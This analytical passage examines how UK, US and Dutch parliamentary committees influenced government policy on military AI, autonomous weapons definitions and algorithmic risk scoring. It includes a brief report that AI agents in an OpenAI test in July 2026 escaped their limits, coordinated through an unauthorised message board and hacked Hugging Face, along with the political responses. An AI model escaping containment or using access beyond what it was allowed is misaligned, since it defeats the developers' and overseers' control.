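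Recommendation 33 asked the ministry to extend the panel's work to armed conflict and autonomous weapons. The ministry answered that this was already within scope. The terms of reference did cover it, but the panel was not meeting, so it reviewed nothing. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, published in August 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, advises armed forces to keep robust safeguards as automation speeds up targeting, and expert advisers are one of the less expensive safeguards.

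### The rulebook, and the policy behind it

The ministry gave a better reply to recommendations 26 and 27, with which it "entirely agrees". The committee wanted to know how five ethical principles from 2022 would work in practice: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reducing bias and harm, and reliability. The ministry pointed to a forthcoming Joint Service Publication (JSP), an internal rulebook for the ministry and the armed forces.

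The Ministry of Defence promised JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, for early 2024 and published it that November. The rules cover an AI system from design through testing to use. Project teams must identify and manage ethical risks throughout, and defence organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee the work. Some of these officers attended the ethics panel as observers in February 2025, according to the ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025* (2025).

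JSP 936 is a substantial change in practice, but the committee can claim little credit for it. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) record Lincoln telling the panel in January 2024 that the ministry had been working on the rules over the previous year. Drone Wars UK and other groups had wanted such guidance for even longer. The inquiry may have affected the draft, since officials were writing it while they gave evidence, but nothing in the published minutes shows that it did. The committee did obtain a public commitment with a rough date, which let outsiders see that the document was late.

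The rulebook also depends on a policy that ministers can change. In its reply, the ministry restated its standard of "context-appropriate human involvement" and wrote that Britain opposed creating or using autonomous weapons without it. It suggested, for example, that a fast air-defence system might act with more autonomy than a weapon in a crowded city. In 2026 ministers were re-examining that position, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Some officials wanted human involvement to be optional, and Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, indicated that machines might choose targets themselves in exceptional circumstances.

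Recommendations 11 and 24 asked for human control and count as accepted. If the policy changes, the ministry will have dropped the commitment behind recommendations it accepted. A member who wants to contest the change can quote a clear sentence from February 2024, although today's ministers didn't write it. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, and Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) notes that by September 2026 Wes Streeting was the third defence secretary since the start of that summer.

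The position on an international instrument has changed less. In October 2026 Stuart Anderson, a Conservative MP, asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. In UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), the Foreign Office minister Uma Kumaran listed a United Nations resolution, talks on "practical risk-reduction measures" and work with NATO, but did not mention an instrument on autonomous weapons, despite the support for a binding standard at the Geneva talks that March.

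### Pushing the way ministers already lean

The Commons Defence Committee, by contrast, mainly complained that the ministry was adopting AI too slowly. One of its sub-committees had begun an inquiry into AI capacity and expertise by January 2024, and a new Defence Committee published the report in January 2025, after the general election. The committee described Britain's defence AI industry as underdeveloped and wanted better data, stronger digital skills and easier access to contracts for smaller companies.

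The government replied in April 2025, while it was finishing the Strategic Defence Review it had started the previous July. The review, published in June, put AI at the centre of its plans for the armed forces. Ministers and the committee wanted much the same thing, so agreement in the reply would be poor evidence that the committee had influenced them.

The response to the Lords report is a rough test of whether governments accept more when a committee asks for what they already want. Six of the report's recommendations asked mainly for more or better military capability: 7 on data, 14 on research, 15 on resilience, 17 on hostile drones, 29 on procurement and 31 on staff. The ministry refused none of these, treating five as under way and deferring the procurement committee. The other 18 asked mostly for limits, safeguards or disclosure, and they received all three refusals and the one new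 concession.

The ministry readily accepted restrictions that repeated its own policy, such as human control and the ethical principles, but resisted requests that would have constrained it in new ways. How far a recommendation departed from existing policy seems to have mattered more than whether it favoured or restrained AI, though this is a small sample from a single report.

Some committees shape their requests around what the government is likely to accept. At a September 2023 hearing, Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces, asked whether there was anything the ministry would like the committee to recommend. The minister, Cartlidge, answered that suggesting recommendations was not his role. Lord Lisvane, the chair, replied that select committees find it helpful to know "which doors might be ajar". A committee that takes such hints can expect a friendlier reply, though its report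 may not have changed government policy much.

Recommendations that a ministry already agrees with can still be useful. Officials who want faster procurement can cite a committee when they argue with the Treasury, and a public promise can protect a programme from cuts. These effects show up in budgets and schedules more than in replies. In the Lords case, the ministry already had a purchasing process that it said had cut the average time to sign a contract from about 240 days to 120, so it could welcome advice to improve procurement without changing anything. Publishing the panel's minutes was a smaller matter, but the ministry had been refusing to do it a month before the hearing.

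## Repeating one question for years: Britain's definition of autonomous weapons

In February 2024 the Ministry of Defence refused, for the third time, a House of Lords committee's request to define autonomous weapons. The first request came in April 2018. The request hardly changed over those six years, but the ministry's own wording and its reasons for refusing did, which makes it possible to see what a committee gains by asking again.

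### A definition no weapon could meet

By 2017 the ministry distinguished automated military systems from autonomous ones. An automated system followed set rules, so anyone who knew the rules could predict what it would do. An autonomous system was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and could use that understanding to choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight.

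Understanding intent means knowing why a commander gave an order. A soldier ordered to hold a bridge so that refugees can cross it will also know not to block the road that leads there. No weapon could reason like that in 2017, and the ministry thought such systems might never exist. In the same guidance, on unmanned aircraft, it stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Under the ministry's definition, this promise ruled out no weapon that an engineer could build.

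The Harpy, an Israeli drone that armed forces had already used in war, can circle over an area and decide which target to attack. The House of Lords' *AI in the UK* (2018) quotes witnesses who disagreed about whether it was an autonomous weapon. Alvin Wilby, a research executive at the defence company Thales, thought it would count as one, while Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at the University of Sheffield, thought its computing was too simple. Under the British definition, the Harpy was clearly just automated, because a drone that compares what it senses with a stored description is following rules. Britain could therefore have bought one, or built a more capable successor, without breaking its promise.

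The British campaign group Article 36 made this objection in 2017 in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*. It argued that the definition would place no limits on weapons whose computers repeatedly choose targets, because no designer would claim that the computers "understand" anything. The ministry had promised to keep weapons under human control but had not explained how much control it meant.

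### The 2018 report and its eight-month deadline

The Lords committee on AI, chaired by Lord Clement-Jones, was a special inquiry committee that dealt mostly with civilian matters such as jobs, data and schools. It gave weapons a few pages and thought the subject deserved its own inquiry. It compared the British definition with those of eight other governments, which Sharkey had supplied. The Dutch definition, which would plainly include the Harpy, covered weapons that pick and attack targets matching preset characteristics once a person has decided to deploy them. None of the eight required a machine to understand anything, a requirement the committee thought could imply some level of sentience.

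The committee concluded in its report of 16 April 2018 that the British definition was "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. It argued that the difference limited Britain's part in international talks and could lead to "an ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry". It wanted a panel of military and AI experts to agree, within eight months, on a definition the same as or similar to the rest of the world's.

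One weakness in this recommendation was that other countries had no agreed definition for Britain to copy. France counted only weapons with no link to the military chain of command, which would exclude almost everything in service. Britain's wording was the most extreme, but its allies also disagreed with one another, and ministers made use of that disagreement.

The government replied on 28 June 2018, according to UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). It wrote that the Ministry of Defence had "no plans to change the definition of an autonomous system" and that a United Nations expert group in Geneva had not agreed on a definition. That group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The reply did not take up the idea of a panel.

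The government could wait indefinitely for the expert group in Geneva to agree on a definition. In the Lords debate on the report that November, about a month before the committee's eight-month deadline, Lord Browne said the group had met in August, failed to agree and recommended meeting again the next year, as it had done the year before. "I suggest to the Government that this expert discussion will never end," he said, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*. He also asked for the separate inquiry into weapons to begin at once.

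### A small concession in an annex

The UK Ministry of Defence had by then made a small concession. In an annex to *Human-machine teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18), its May 2018 paper on how people and machines might fight together, it acknowledged that there was no agreed boundary between automated and autonomous systems, because people use the words differently in different settings. In technical conversation even a landmine can count as autonomous, since it works without continuing human control. In law and ethics, the word suggests an agent that makes its own decisions, and the ministry expected no machine to meet that standard in the foreseeable future.

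The annex then offered a third approach, which treated autonomy as a matter of degree that varies with the task. For example, a drone might steer itself entirely while a person chooses its targets. This was much closer to how other governments discussed the subject. But the glossary still contained the old definition in full, and after this note appeared, ministers told the Lords they had no plans to change that definition.

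The note also gives an example of why definitions need care. Nevada legislators, writing a law to allow driverless cars on public roads, defined an autonomous vehicle as one that used AI in place of human decisions. That definition turned out to include ordinary new cars with crash avoidance and anti-lock brakes, and the legislators had to repeal the law.

### NATO's definition replaces the old one

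With the AI committee closed, no committee was responsible for following up on the government's answer. The Lords therefore let their Liaison Committee, which is separate from the Commons one, return to the recommendations of finished inquiries. The AI report was the first to be reviewed this way, and some of the original members returned to help. The follow-up report, *No Room for Complacency*, came out in December 2020, just after the prime minister had announced a defence centre for AI and autonomous systems. The committee wanted the centre's first priority to be aligning Britain's definition of autonomous weapons with those of its partners.

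The UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gave a quite different answer from the one in 2018. Britain no longer required an autonomous system to understand anyone's intent, and had accepted NATO's definition. Under that definition, an autonomous system decides and acts to reach goals within set limits, based on its knowledge and its assessment of the situation, and may behave unexpectedly in the process.

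But NATO's term, as the government pointed out, covers any machine, including an unarmed supply truck. The government wrote that the ministry had no operative definition of autonomous weapons. It argued that the term was too subjective and that, without international agreement, there was "no common standard against which to align". The reply included a table comparing how governments and organisations define these terms. The United States and France each had an entry for autonomous weapons, and the British entry read "No operative definition".

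In less than three years, Britain had gone from a definition that no weapon could meet to no definition at all. In a debate on 25 May 2022, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 25th May 2022* (2022), Clement-Jones acknowledged the change but complained about the remaining gap. Browne thought the reply proved the committee right to warn of complacency.

### The 2022 phrase

Three weeks later the Ministry of Defence published the policy it had been promising, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". A person might meet this requirement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits on its operation beforehand. As an example, the ministry said that a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may need defences that open fire faster than a human could react.

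The 2017 promise survived almost word for word. Britain still had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, but the ministry now linked the promise to weapons that attack without context-appropriate human involvement. The new wording could cover a drone like the Harpy. Whoever launches one decides where it will search and what kind of target it will look for. If the ministry thinks that is enough involvement in the circumstances, the drone is acceptable, and if not, the promise rules it out. The new promise is better than the old one because it applies to weapons that exist, though the ministry still decides which of them it covers.

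The UK members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed the end of the old language, which they called "sci-fi-esque", but objected that the new phrase "could mean almost anything". They noted, in Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, that the ministry had not limited how long or over how wide an area a weapon could operate, required operators to understand what would trigger an attack, or settled whether a machine could fire on people at all. Baroness Goldie, a defence minister, answered a written question that September by promising "further elaboration" of the phrase, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022).

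The ministry did not use the expert critics available to it. Richard Moyes, a co-founder of Article 36, sat on its AI ethics panel, but according to an annex to the policy, the panel had no part in writing the section on lethal autonomous weapons.

### Two definitions, and a refusal with reasons

The separate inquiry began in 2023, with Browne as a member. According to UK Parliament's summary of the report, the ministry told the new committee that terms for these weapons had "acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation". It also said that a narrow definition would soon be outdated and might hold back international talks.

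Some witnesses from outside government were also wary of defining autonomous weapons. One warned, in a transcript that UK Parliament published, that most definitions would include missiles that have homed in on enemy radar since the 1980s. Taniel Yusef, of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, told the AI in Weapons Systems Committee that treaty negotiations almost never begin with an agreed definition, so insisting on one first could be an obstacle. Lord Grocott, a member of the committee, was "pretty astonished" at how little agreement there was on the subject under discussion.

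The committee nevertheless proposed its own definitions in *Proceed with Caution*. It described a fully autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further action by an operator. A partially autonomous weapon would have varying degrees of autonomy in critical functions such as identifying or intercepting a target. Because the committee had written the wording that earlier committees had asked the government to find, ministers could no longer answer that the drafting was too difficult.

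In February 2024 the Ministry of Defence rejected both definitions and gave four main reasons:

- Existing law already prohibits the irresponsible uses that worried the committee.
- Campaigners tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons. The ministry called this a threat to British defence interests, at the worst possible time, given Russia's war in Ukraine.
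- The committee's wording described what a system could do and ignored the controls around it. A ban could therefore catch a weapon whose users had prevented it from ever acting autonomously.
- Hostile states would use legal restrictions to hold Britain back and ignore the restrictions themselves.

The third reason is the strongest. Many drones could attack on their own if someone changed their software, and a definition based on what a weapon could do would cover all of them. But that is an argument for better drafting, for instance by defining how a weapon operates instead of the weapon itself. The second reason is weaker, because the United States has had an official definition for years without agreeing to a ban.

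The committee's wording would probably have caused another difficulty, which the ministry did not mention. In 2018 the ministry had accepted that Phalanx, an automatic gun that protects ships from incoming missiles, was "very highly automated", but denied that it was autonomous. Under the committee's wording, Phalanx could well count as fully autonomous when it fires without an operator. Ministers would then have had to withdraw their promise that Britain possessed no such weapons, or explain why some were acceptable. The exception would not have been hard to justify, since few people object to shooting down missiles, but it would have been an awkward correction after years of denials.

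Repeated questioning drew out a franker answer. In 2018 the government was waiting for agreement in Geneva, and in 2023 it feared that a poor definition would hinder the talks. By 2024 it mainly feared that a definition would help the talks produce a treaty it did not want. The Earl of Minto, answering a Lords debate as minister that April, confirmed this when he called a swift agreement on an international instrument "a gift to our adversaries", according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Lisvane had opened the debate by saying he was "not convinced" that a lasting definition was impossible, as Parallel Parliament's *Friday 19th April 2024* (2024) records. Browne added that even a provisional definition would save members from guessing at the government's approach.

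### The position in late 2026

Labour ministers inherited the refusal to define autonomous weapons. The argument has since moved to the phrase Britain uses instead of a definition, and ministers have been reconsidering that phrase this year. Without a definition, it is Britain's only stated test for whether a weapon is unacceptable. If ministers weaken it, they could permit a wider range of weapons while still saying that Britain has no fully autonomous ones.

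The Foreign Office's October answer still reflected Britain's preference in Geneva for norms of good practice over a new treaty. According to Drone Wars' *Proceed with caution* (2023), the Lords committee had found Britain's reliance on the expert group "surprising" because a year of meetings had produced no substantive results.

On 21 November 2026 governments in the talks agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draw up a text, though they left open whether it would be legally binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Any text has to settle which weapons it covers, so British negotiators will need a view on how to define autonomous weapons, a question ministers have declined to answer at home.

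### Who moved the ministry

*Shifting definitions* (2018), by the campaign group Article 36, says the catalyst for the May 2018 concept note had "likely been persistent pressure" from civil society and parliamentarians, above all the Lords AI committee. Article 36 was similarly careful in 2022, when it said members' work appeared to have played a role in forcing the government to explain itself. The group was among those applying the pressure, so it had a reason to think the pressure worked, and the dates only partly support its claim.

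| Change in the British position | What Parliament had done | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017: admits that other countries define autonomy differently | No committee report yet | UN expert talks due in November |
| May 2018: treats autonomy as a matter of degree | Lords report a month earlier | UN expert meeting in April |
| By February 2021: drops the test of understanding intent | Two committee reports and a debate | NATO had agreed its own definition |
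| June 2022: requires context-appropriate human involvement | Lords debate three weeks earlier | A defence AI strategy in preparation since at least early 2021 |
| May 2023: backs a joint text in Geneva with wording close to the American definition | Weapons inquiry under way | Allies had put their names to the same text |

The first change came before the Lords reported. The second came so soon after the report that the report is unlikely to have prompted it, since a doctrine paper usually takes longer than a month to write and approve. The committee's hearings might have prompted it, because Sharkey had attacked the definition there. Officials may have rewritten the passage because they expected criticism, which would be an anticipated reaction.

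The third change matters most, and NATO is its most likely cause. The old definition came from a British supplement to the alliance's shared glossary, and a national entry has much less purpose once the allies agree on a common one. The wording would probably have gone even if the Lords had never noticed it. The committee could still have played a part, since British officials may have argued for a new NATO term because they were tired of defending the old one. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations at the University of Southampton, also credited the allies for the 2023 change, telling the Lords committee that they were making the government less cautious about definitions.

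The campaigners may have had more effect on the 2022 policy than the committee did. In 2018 Article 36 advised the ministry not to rush into a new definition, and instead to explain what human control it would require. The ministry did roughly that, although in far less detail than Article 36 wanted. But by 2018 many governments at the Geneva talks were also coming to see human control as the central issue, so the ministry could have adopted the same approach by following the talks.

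The internal advice on which the ministry accepted NATO's definition, some time before February 2021, would settle most of this. The committee deserves a share of the credit if officials listed the Lords' criticism among their reasons, but very little if they treated the change as a routine glossary update. Dated drafts of the 2018 annex would answer the smaller question of whether that passage existed before the hearings. Departments do not usually publish such papers, though a freedom of information request might obtain them, as one did for the ethics panel's records.

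The available evidence suggests that the committees made the old definition embarrassing to defend and got fuller explanations from ministers each time. They could not choose what replaced it. Once the old wording was gone, the ministry preferred a phrase it could interpret case by case, and it could respond to every further request for a definition by declining to adopt one.

A narrower question would be harder to avoid. A committee could name a particular drone and ask whether Britain's promise covers it and who in the ministry decided that. The minister would have to say yes or no, or admit that nobody had decided.

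## Hearings, letters and public exposure

Feinstein's figures suggest that hearings make American agencies somewhat less likely to repeat a failure, but the figures show little about what happens inside a department after a committee calls its minister to give evidence.

### Inside a hearing

The committee tells the department which witnesses it wants, when, and on what subject. Officials then write the minister a briefing pack, which is mostly a list of questions that members might ask, each with an agreed answer. If two teams disagree about who runs a programme, or nobody knows when a promised document will appear, officials find out while preparing these answers, some days before the hearing. They can then fix the problem, prepare an announcement, or agree on wording that will get the minister through the hearing.

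A published transcript records whatever the witness concedes or promises at the hearing. British ministers rarely give evidence on oath, but under the Ministerial Code they should correct any mistake as soon as they can. After the hearing, the committee can write to ask for anything the witness promised and set a deadline, so that a late answer is easy to spot.

As part of its inquiry into military AI, the Commons Defence Sub-Committee held a hearing on the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy on 19 March 2024. *MOD to face questions on the UK's defence AI capabilities* (2024) lists the witnesses as James Cartlidge, then the procurement minister; Paul Lincoln, the official responsible for AI day to day; and Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, the deputy commander of UK Strategic Command.

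The first session, held a month earlier, had given members a rough idea of what to expect. The sub-committee published it as *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2024). The retired air marshal Edward Stringer told members that whole paragraphs of the 2022 strategy repeated papers from 2018, and compared the armed forces' efforts to "digital baubles on an analogue Christmas tree". Simona Soare, of Lancaster University, described agencies that record promising start-ups in a spreadsheet and contact them months later, when the companies may already have run out of money.

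*Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2024), the transcript of the Defence Sub-Committee's March session, shows that the ministry had prepared well. Lincoln had figures ready on spending with smaller companies, the 60-odd datasets that developers could now use, and the 93% of digital milestones the ministry had met the year before. About 40 senior leaders were taking a course on digital matters, and one of its six sessions so far had covered AI.

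Richard Drax, a Conservative member, asked how far the ministry had got towards its own goal of being "AI-ready". Cartlidge talked about pockets of excellence, and Lincoln about a "tipping point" at which "key enablers" would mature. Drax asked again, "Is the MoD AI-ready? That is the question, Minister." Cartlidge said the ministry was using AI in important areas, then asked himself whether every part of it was at the highest level of preparedness and answered, "No. I would like to go a lot further."

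Cartlidge's admission meant the committee did not have to prove the point itself. An engineer from Lockheed Martin had already told members that the ministry was probably not AI-ready, but a department can dismiss a supplier's opinion more easily than its own minister's. The Defence Committee's January 2025 report, also called *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025), quoted Cartlidge and concluded that the ministry was "by its own admission" not ready. It asked for an update on every objective in the strategy and an action plan explaining how the ministry would measure its progress.

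Something similar arrived 17 months later. In the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to staff, John Healey, then defence secretary, and four other defence leaders promised a new approach to AI, in which each area of defence would write its own implementation and action plans with measurable tasks. They gave the Strategic Defence Review and the lessons of Ukraine as their reasons and did not mention the committee. The hearing deserves credit for the admission but very little for the plan, because the committee's industry witnesses had wanted the same thing and any competent review would probably have recommended it.

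### Promises without dates

The follow-up was much weaker. On 19 March the witnesses promised to send information on progress towards the strategy's four objectives, on how long security vetting takes (unless they could find the figures before the session ended), and on how many people the forces retain for their cyber skills. Nobody set a deadline. UK Parliament's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence*, the inquiry's public page, lists reports but no correspondence. The ministry may still have sent the information, since committees don't publish everything. But in the January 2025 report the committee asked again about progress on the same four objectives, so anything the ministry sent had not settled the matter.

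The general election of July 2024 also took place before the sub-committee could report. At the hearing, Cartlidge had invited members to agree on milestones for reforming defence procurement and to hold the ministry to them. He had also hoped to return in a few months to report more progress, but by then the Conservatives were out of office. A promise made at a hearing depends partly on the minister who made it, because a successor can let it drop.

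The new committee continued to work from the evidence already collected. Emma Lewell-Buck, who had chaired the sub-committee, presented the report to the Commons on 13 January 2025. Hansard's *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025) records that the procedure was for MPs to question Lewell-Buck, not a minister, so the session produced no further information from the government. Julian Lewis, a Conservative MP, asked whether the ministry had specialists who could properly assess proposed weapons. Ten months after the minister had appeared before the sub-committee for an hour and a half, Lewell-Buck answered that "we still do not have a clear picture" of what the ministry was doing with AI.

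Ministers sometimes say things in hearings that would be cut from a written reply. Sarah Atherton, a Conservative member, asked the minister, Cartlidge, to define meaningful human control. He offered the ministry's phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", and a colleague of Atherton's laughed. Cartlidge then said of Phalanx, the automatic naval gun, "You could say that that is autonomous," before explaining that people set its limits and switch it on.

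The ministry had denied in 2018 that Britain possessed an autonomous weapon, so an MP could have asked Cartlidge whether it had one after all, and which other systems were like it. But the sub-committee had agreed to leave lethal autonomous weapons to the Lords, whose committee had already closed. The report did not examine the subject, and no committee was in a position to use the admission.

### Sam Altman before the Senate

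In the best-known hearing on AI, on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. ChatGPT had been released six months earlier. Altman suggested that Congress create an agency to license the most capable models, set safety standards and require independent audits. Senators used to companies resisting regulation were struck that he asked for it. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed a licensing system that September, but Congress never passed it.

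The executive did act that year. In July the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, to test their models before release and share information about risks. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

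There is little evidence that the hearing led to the order, and officials would probably have written much the same one without it. The White House had published principles for automated systems in October 2022, and on 4 May 2023, twelve days before the hearing, it had called in the heads of four AI companies, including Altman. The order also left out the hearing's main proposal, a licensing agency. The witnesses were Altman, an IBM executive and an academic, so no federal official had to prepare answers or defend a decision, and the hearing did not put the kind of direct pressure on a department that Cartlidge's did. It may have made the order somewhat easier for the White House to defend politically, and it certainly showed a large audience that the companies themselves saw risks.

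### Four questions about an escaped AI

A letter takes less work than a hearing, and a committee chair can send one within days of an event. In July 2026 several AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped the limits OpenAI had set for a test. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to AI minister Kanishka Narayan with four questions about the incident and asked for answers by 18 September (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She planned to publish the letter and the reply.

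Narayan's written statement to the Commons on 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), covered the same incident and several others but did not mention the letter.

| What Onwurah asked | What the statement offered |
|---|---|
| What the incident means for Britain's AI safety framework | A general warning that safeguards must keep pace, and a promise to consider clearer or stronger cyber-security rules and guidance |
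| Which rules require anyone to report such incidents, and whether they are adequate | Nothing |
| What ministers have discussed with AI developers about containing their systems, and how far they trust the developers' testing | A description of AISI's work with developers, but no account of any discussions and no view on the testing |
| Whether voluntary commitments are still enough, or the government is considering new legal duties | Nothing on voluntary commitments; a mention of a cyber-security bill already in preparation |

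Narayan also covered things Onwurah had not asked about. Anthropic and AISI had both reported incidents, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI had stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. Narayan wrote that existing security practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". The government had also committed £115 million to two programmes, one of which would build a capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

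The committee's letter probably did not prompt the statement. The letter went online at two o'clock on a Friday afternoon, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Chair to Minister for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the statement followed on the Monday. It drew on the work of AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence investment plan, and officials are unlikely to have written and cleared all that over a weekend. If they had written it to satisfy Onwurah, they would presumably have answered more of the letter's questions.

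The incidents best explain why there was a statement at all. One had happened inside a government body, which made it hard to stay quiet, and American politicians had been asking about the others for weeks. Representative Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress wrote to both companies on 10 August.

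The summer's change of government probably helps explain the date of the statement. In April, Narayan signed a reply to Onwurah on technology sovereignty (2026) as a junior minister in the science department. By September the AI minister worked from the Cabinet Office and attended Cabinet, and Onwurah's letter opened with congratulations on the new role. A newly promoted minister has reason to set out a position early, and Parliament does not normally sit in August. The letter may have determined the exact day or prevented a delay.

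McDonald's reply, discussed below, left the safety questions for Narayan to answer separately. The question about new law came up again that month in a letter from Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and science. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not commit it to any of them.

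### The other half of the same letter

Onwurah's letter looks much more effective on its second subject. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, a lot of it in AI. Clifford, whose new job with Anthropic became public on 2 September, meant to remain ARIA's chair. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked four questions about how the government had assessed it.

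Clifford decided to resign two days later, on 6 September. McDonald (2026), the science minister, gave the background in a reply to Onwurah on 18 September, the day it was due. Officials had known about the Anthropic job since 31 July. In August they settled on safeguards and concluded that Clifford could do both jobs, provided Clifford stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic. So the government had already made its decision, which lasted four days after the public heard about it.

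Onwurah was probably not the only person who objected, and Clifford's resignation letter gave a different reason, that he did not want to "distract from the vital work that ARIA does". Publicity alone might have led him to resign. But the committee had named the conflict in an official document and asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage, and ministers would have had to answer publicly within two weeks. This probably made staying less attractive.

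The disclosures that followed are easier to attribute, because McDonald wrote that they were in response to Onwurah's questions, including further ones she raised on 7 September. Clifford would stay until 6 November while the department looked for a successor. Until then, ARIA would not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and would report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. Without the letter, people outside government would probably not have learned when officials first knew, or what they had agreed in August.

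The letter asked for a resignation and a legal duty to report AI incidents. One person can resign over a weekend, but the legal duty needs agreement between departments, time in Parliament and a decision to impose costs on companies that Britain wants to attract. A chair's deadline does little to speed these up.

American legislators sent their questions directly to the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered Casar's group, but on 2 September Casar complained that neither had been as open as the members had asked. Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026) reports that Hawley, who had questioned Altman in 2023, sent OpenAI 16 questions and gave it until 1 October to answer. Hawley thought it reckless that OpenAI had continued testing after it detected the behaviour. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach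 of AI startup* (2026) describes separate queries from senators of both parties. Writing to a company brings the questions closer to the people who know what happened. But a company owes legislators no duty comparable to a minister's duty to Parliament, and if its answer is inadequate, they need a subpoena or a law to get more information.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Public exposure did far more damage to a government in the Netherlands, where a parliamentary committee investigated how the tax authority had treated parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over roughly a decade, the authority had wrongly pursued tens of thousands of these parents as fraudsters. Officials read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not account for a small part of a year's childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. They also refused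 a reasonable repayment plan to parents they labelled grossly negligent. Families lost their homes, and some broke up.

From 2013 the benefits office used a model that learned from past cases to give each application a risk score. Staff then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they were not told why an application had scored highly. Until 2018, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in July 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

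The software raised some families' chances of a check, but the penalty came from the all-or-nothing rule, which turned a missing receipt into a crushing debt. Many other victims came under suspicion because a fraud team was investigating the agency that arranged their childcare.

In November 2020 the committee questioned officials and ministers under oath, using a short form of the Dutch parliamentary inquiry, which can legally compel witnesses. One witness, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, had advised in 2017 that the office was acting unlawfully and should compensate parents, but her superiors had not followed her advice. In its report of 17 December, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the committee concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers and officials, but also the parliament that had passed the law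 and the judges who had upheld its harsh application. The committee concentrated on these people and the law, and the Data Protection Authority made the more precise findings about the risk model.

Prime Minister Mark Rutte's entire cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, before members had debated the report. No committee could have ordered the resignation, although the chamber could have removed the government by withdrawing its confidence. Resigning also had fairly limited consequences, because an election was due in March. Ministers stayed on as caretakers, Rutte's party came first in the election, and he led the next government.

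There is nonetheless a strong case that the inquiry caused the cabinet's fall. The scandal had been public for years, thanks to the parents' lawyers, journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, and two persistent members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten. A junior finance minister had resigned over it in December 2019, while the rest of the cabinet stayed on. But in the following year, senior people had to account for their actions under oath, and a committee chaired by a member of a governing party then published a damning verdict. The cabinet resigned four weeks later and gave the scandal as its reason.

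The rules on government algorithms came more slowly, and the inquiry can claim less of the credit for them:

- In 2021 the interior ministry published a method, developed at Utrecht University, for assessing what an algorithm might do to people's human rights. The following April the lower house passed a motion asking the government to make such assessments compulsory before public bodies use algorithms to judge people. A motion is not a law, and this one did not become one.
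- In December 2022 the government opened a public register of the algorithms its agencies use. Agencies could at first choose whether to list theirs, so a missing entry meant little.
- In 2023 the Data Protection Authority set up a unit to coordinate the supervision of algorithms across the Dutch state.
- The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats systems that assess people's eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, and imposes legal duties on those who supply and use them. The European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, after several years of preparation, so the Dutch case gave its supporters an example more than it gave them the idea.

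The inquiry also criticised the government for giving members of parliament late and incomplete information. In response, ministers began during 2021 to publish the internal notes behind the proposals and letters they sent to parliament. This may be the most useful result for other committees, because members can now check what officials advised without holding an inquiry.

The government promised each affected parent at least €30,000 but took years to work through the claims. The lower house then held a full inquiry into the state's whole approach to fraud, which reported in February 2024 and warned that the same thing could happen again.

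## Non-binding instructions in US committee reports

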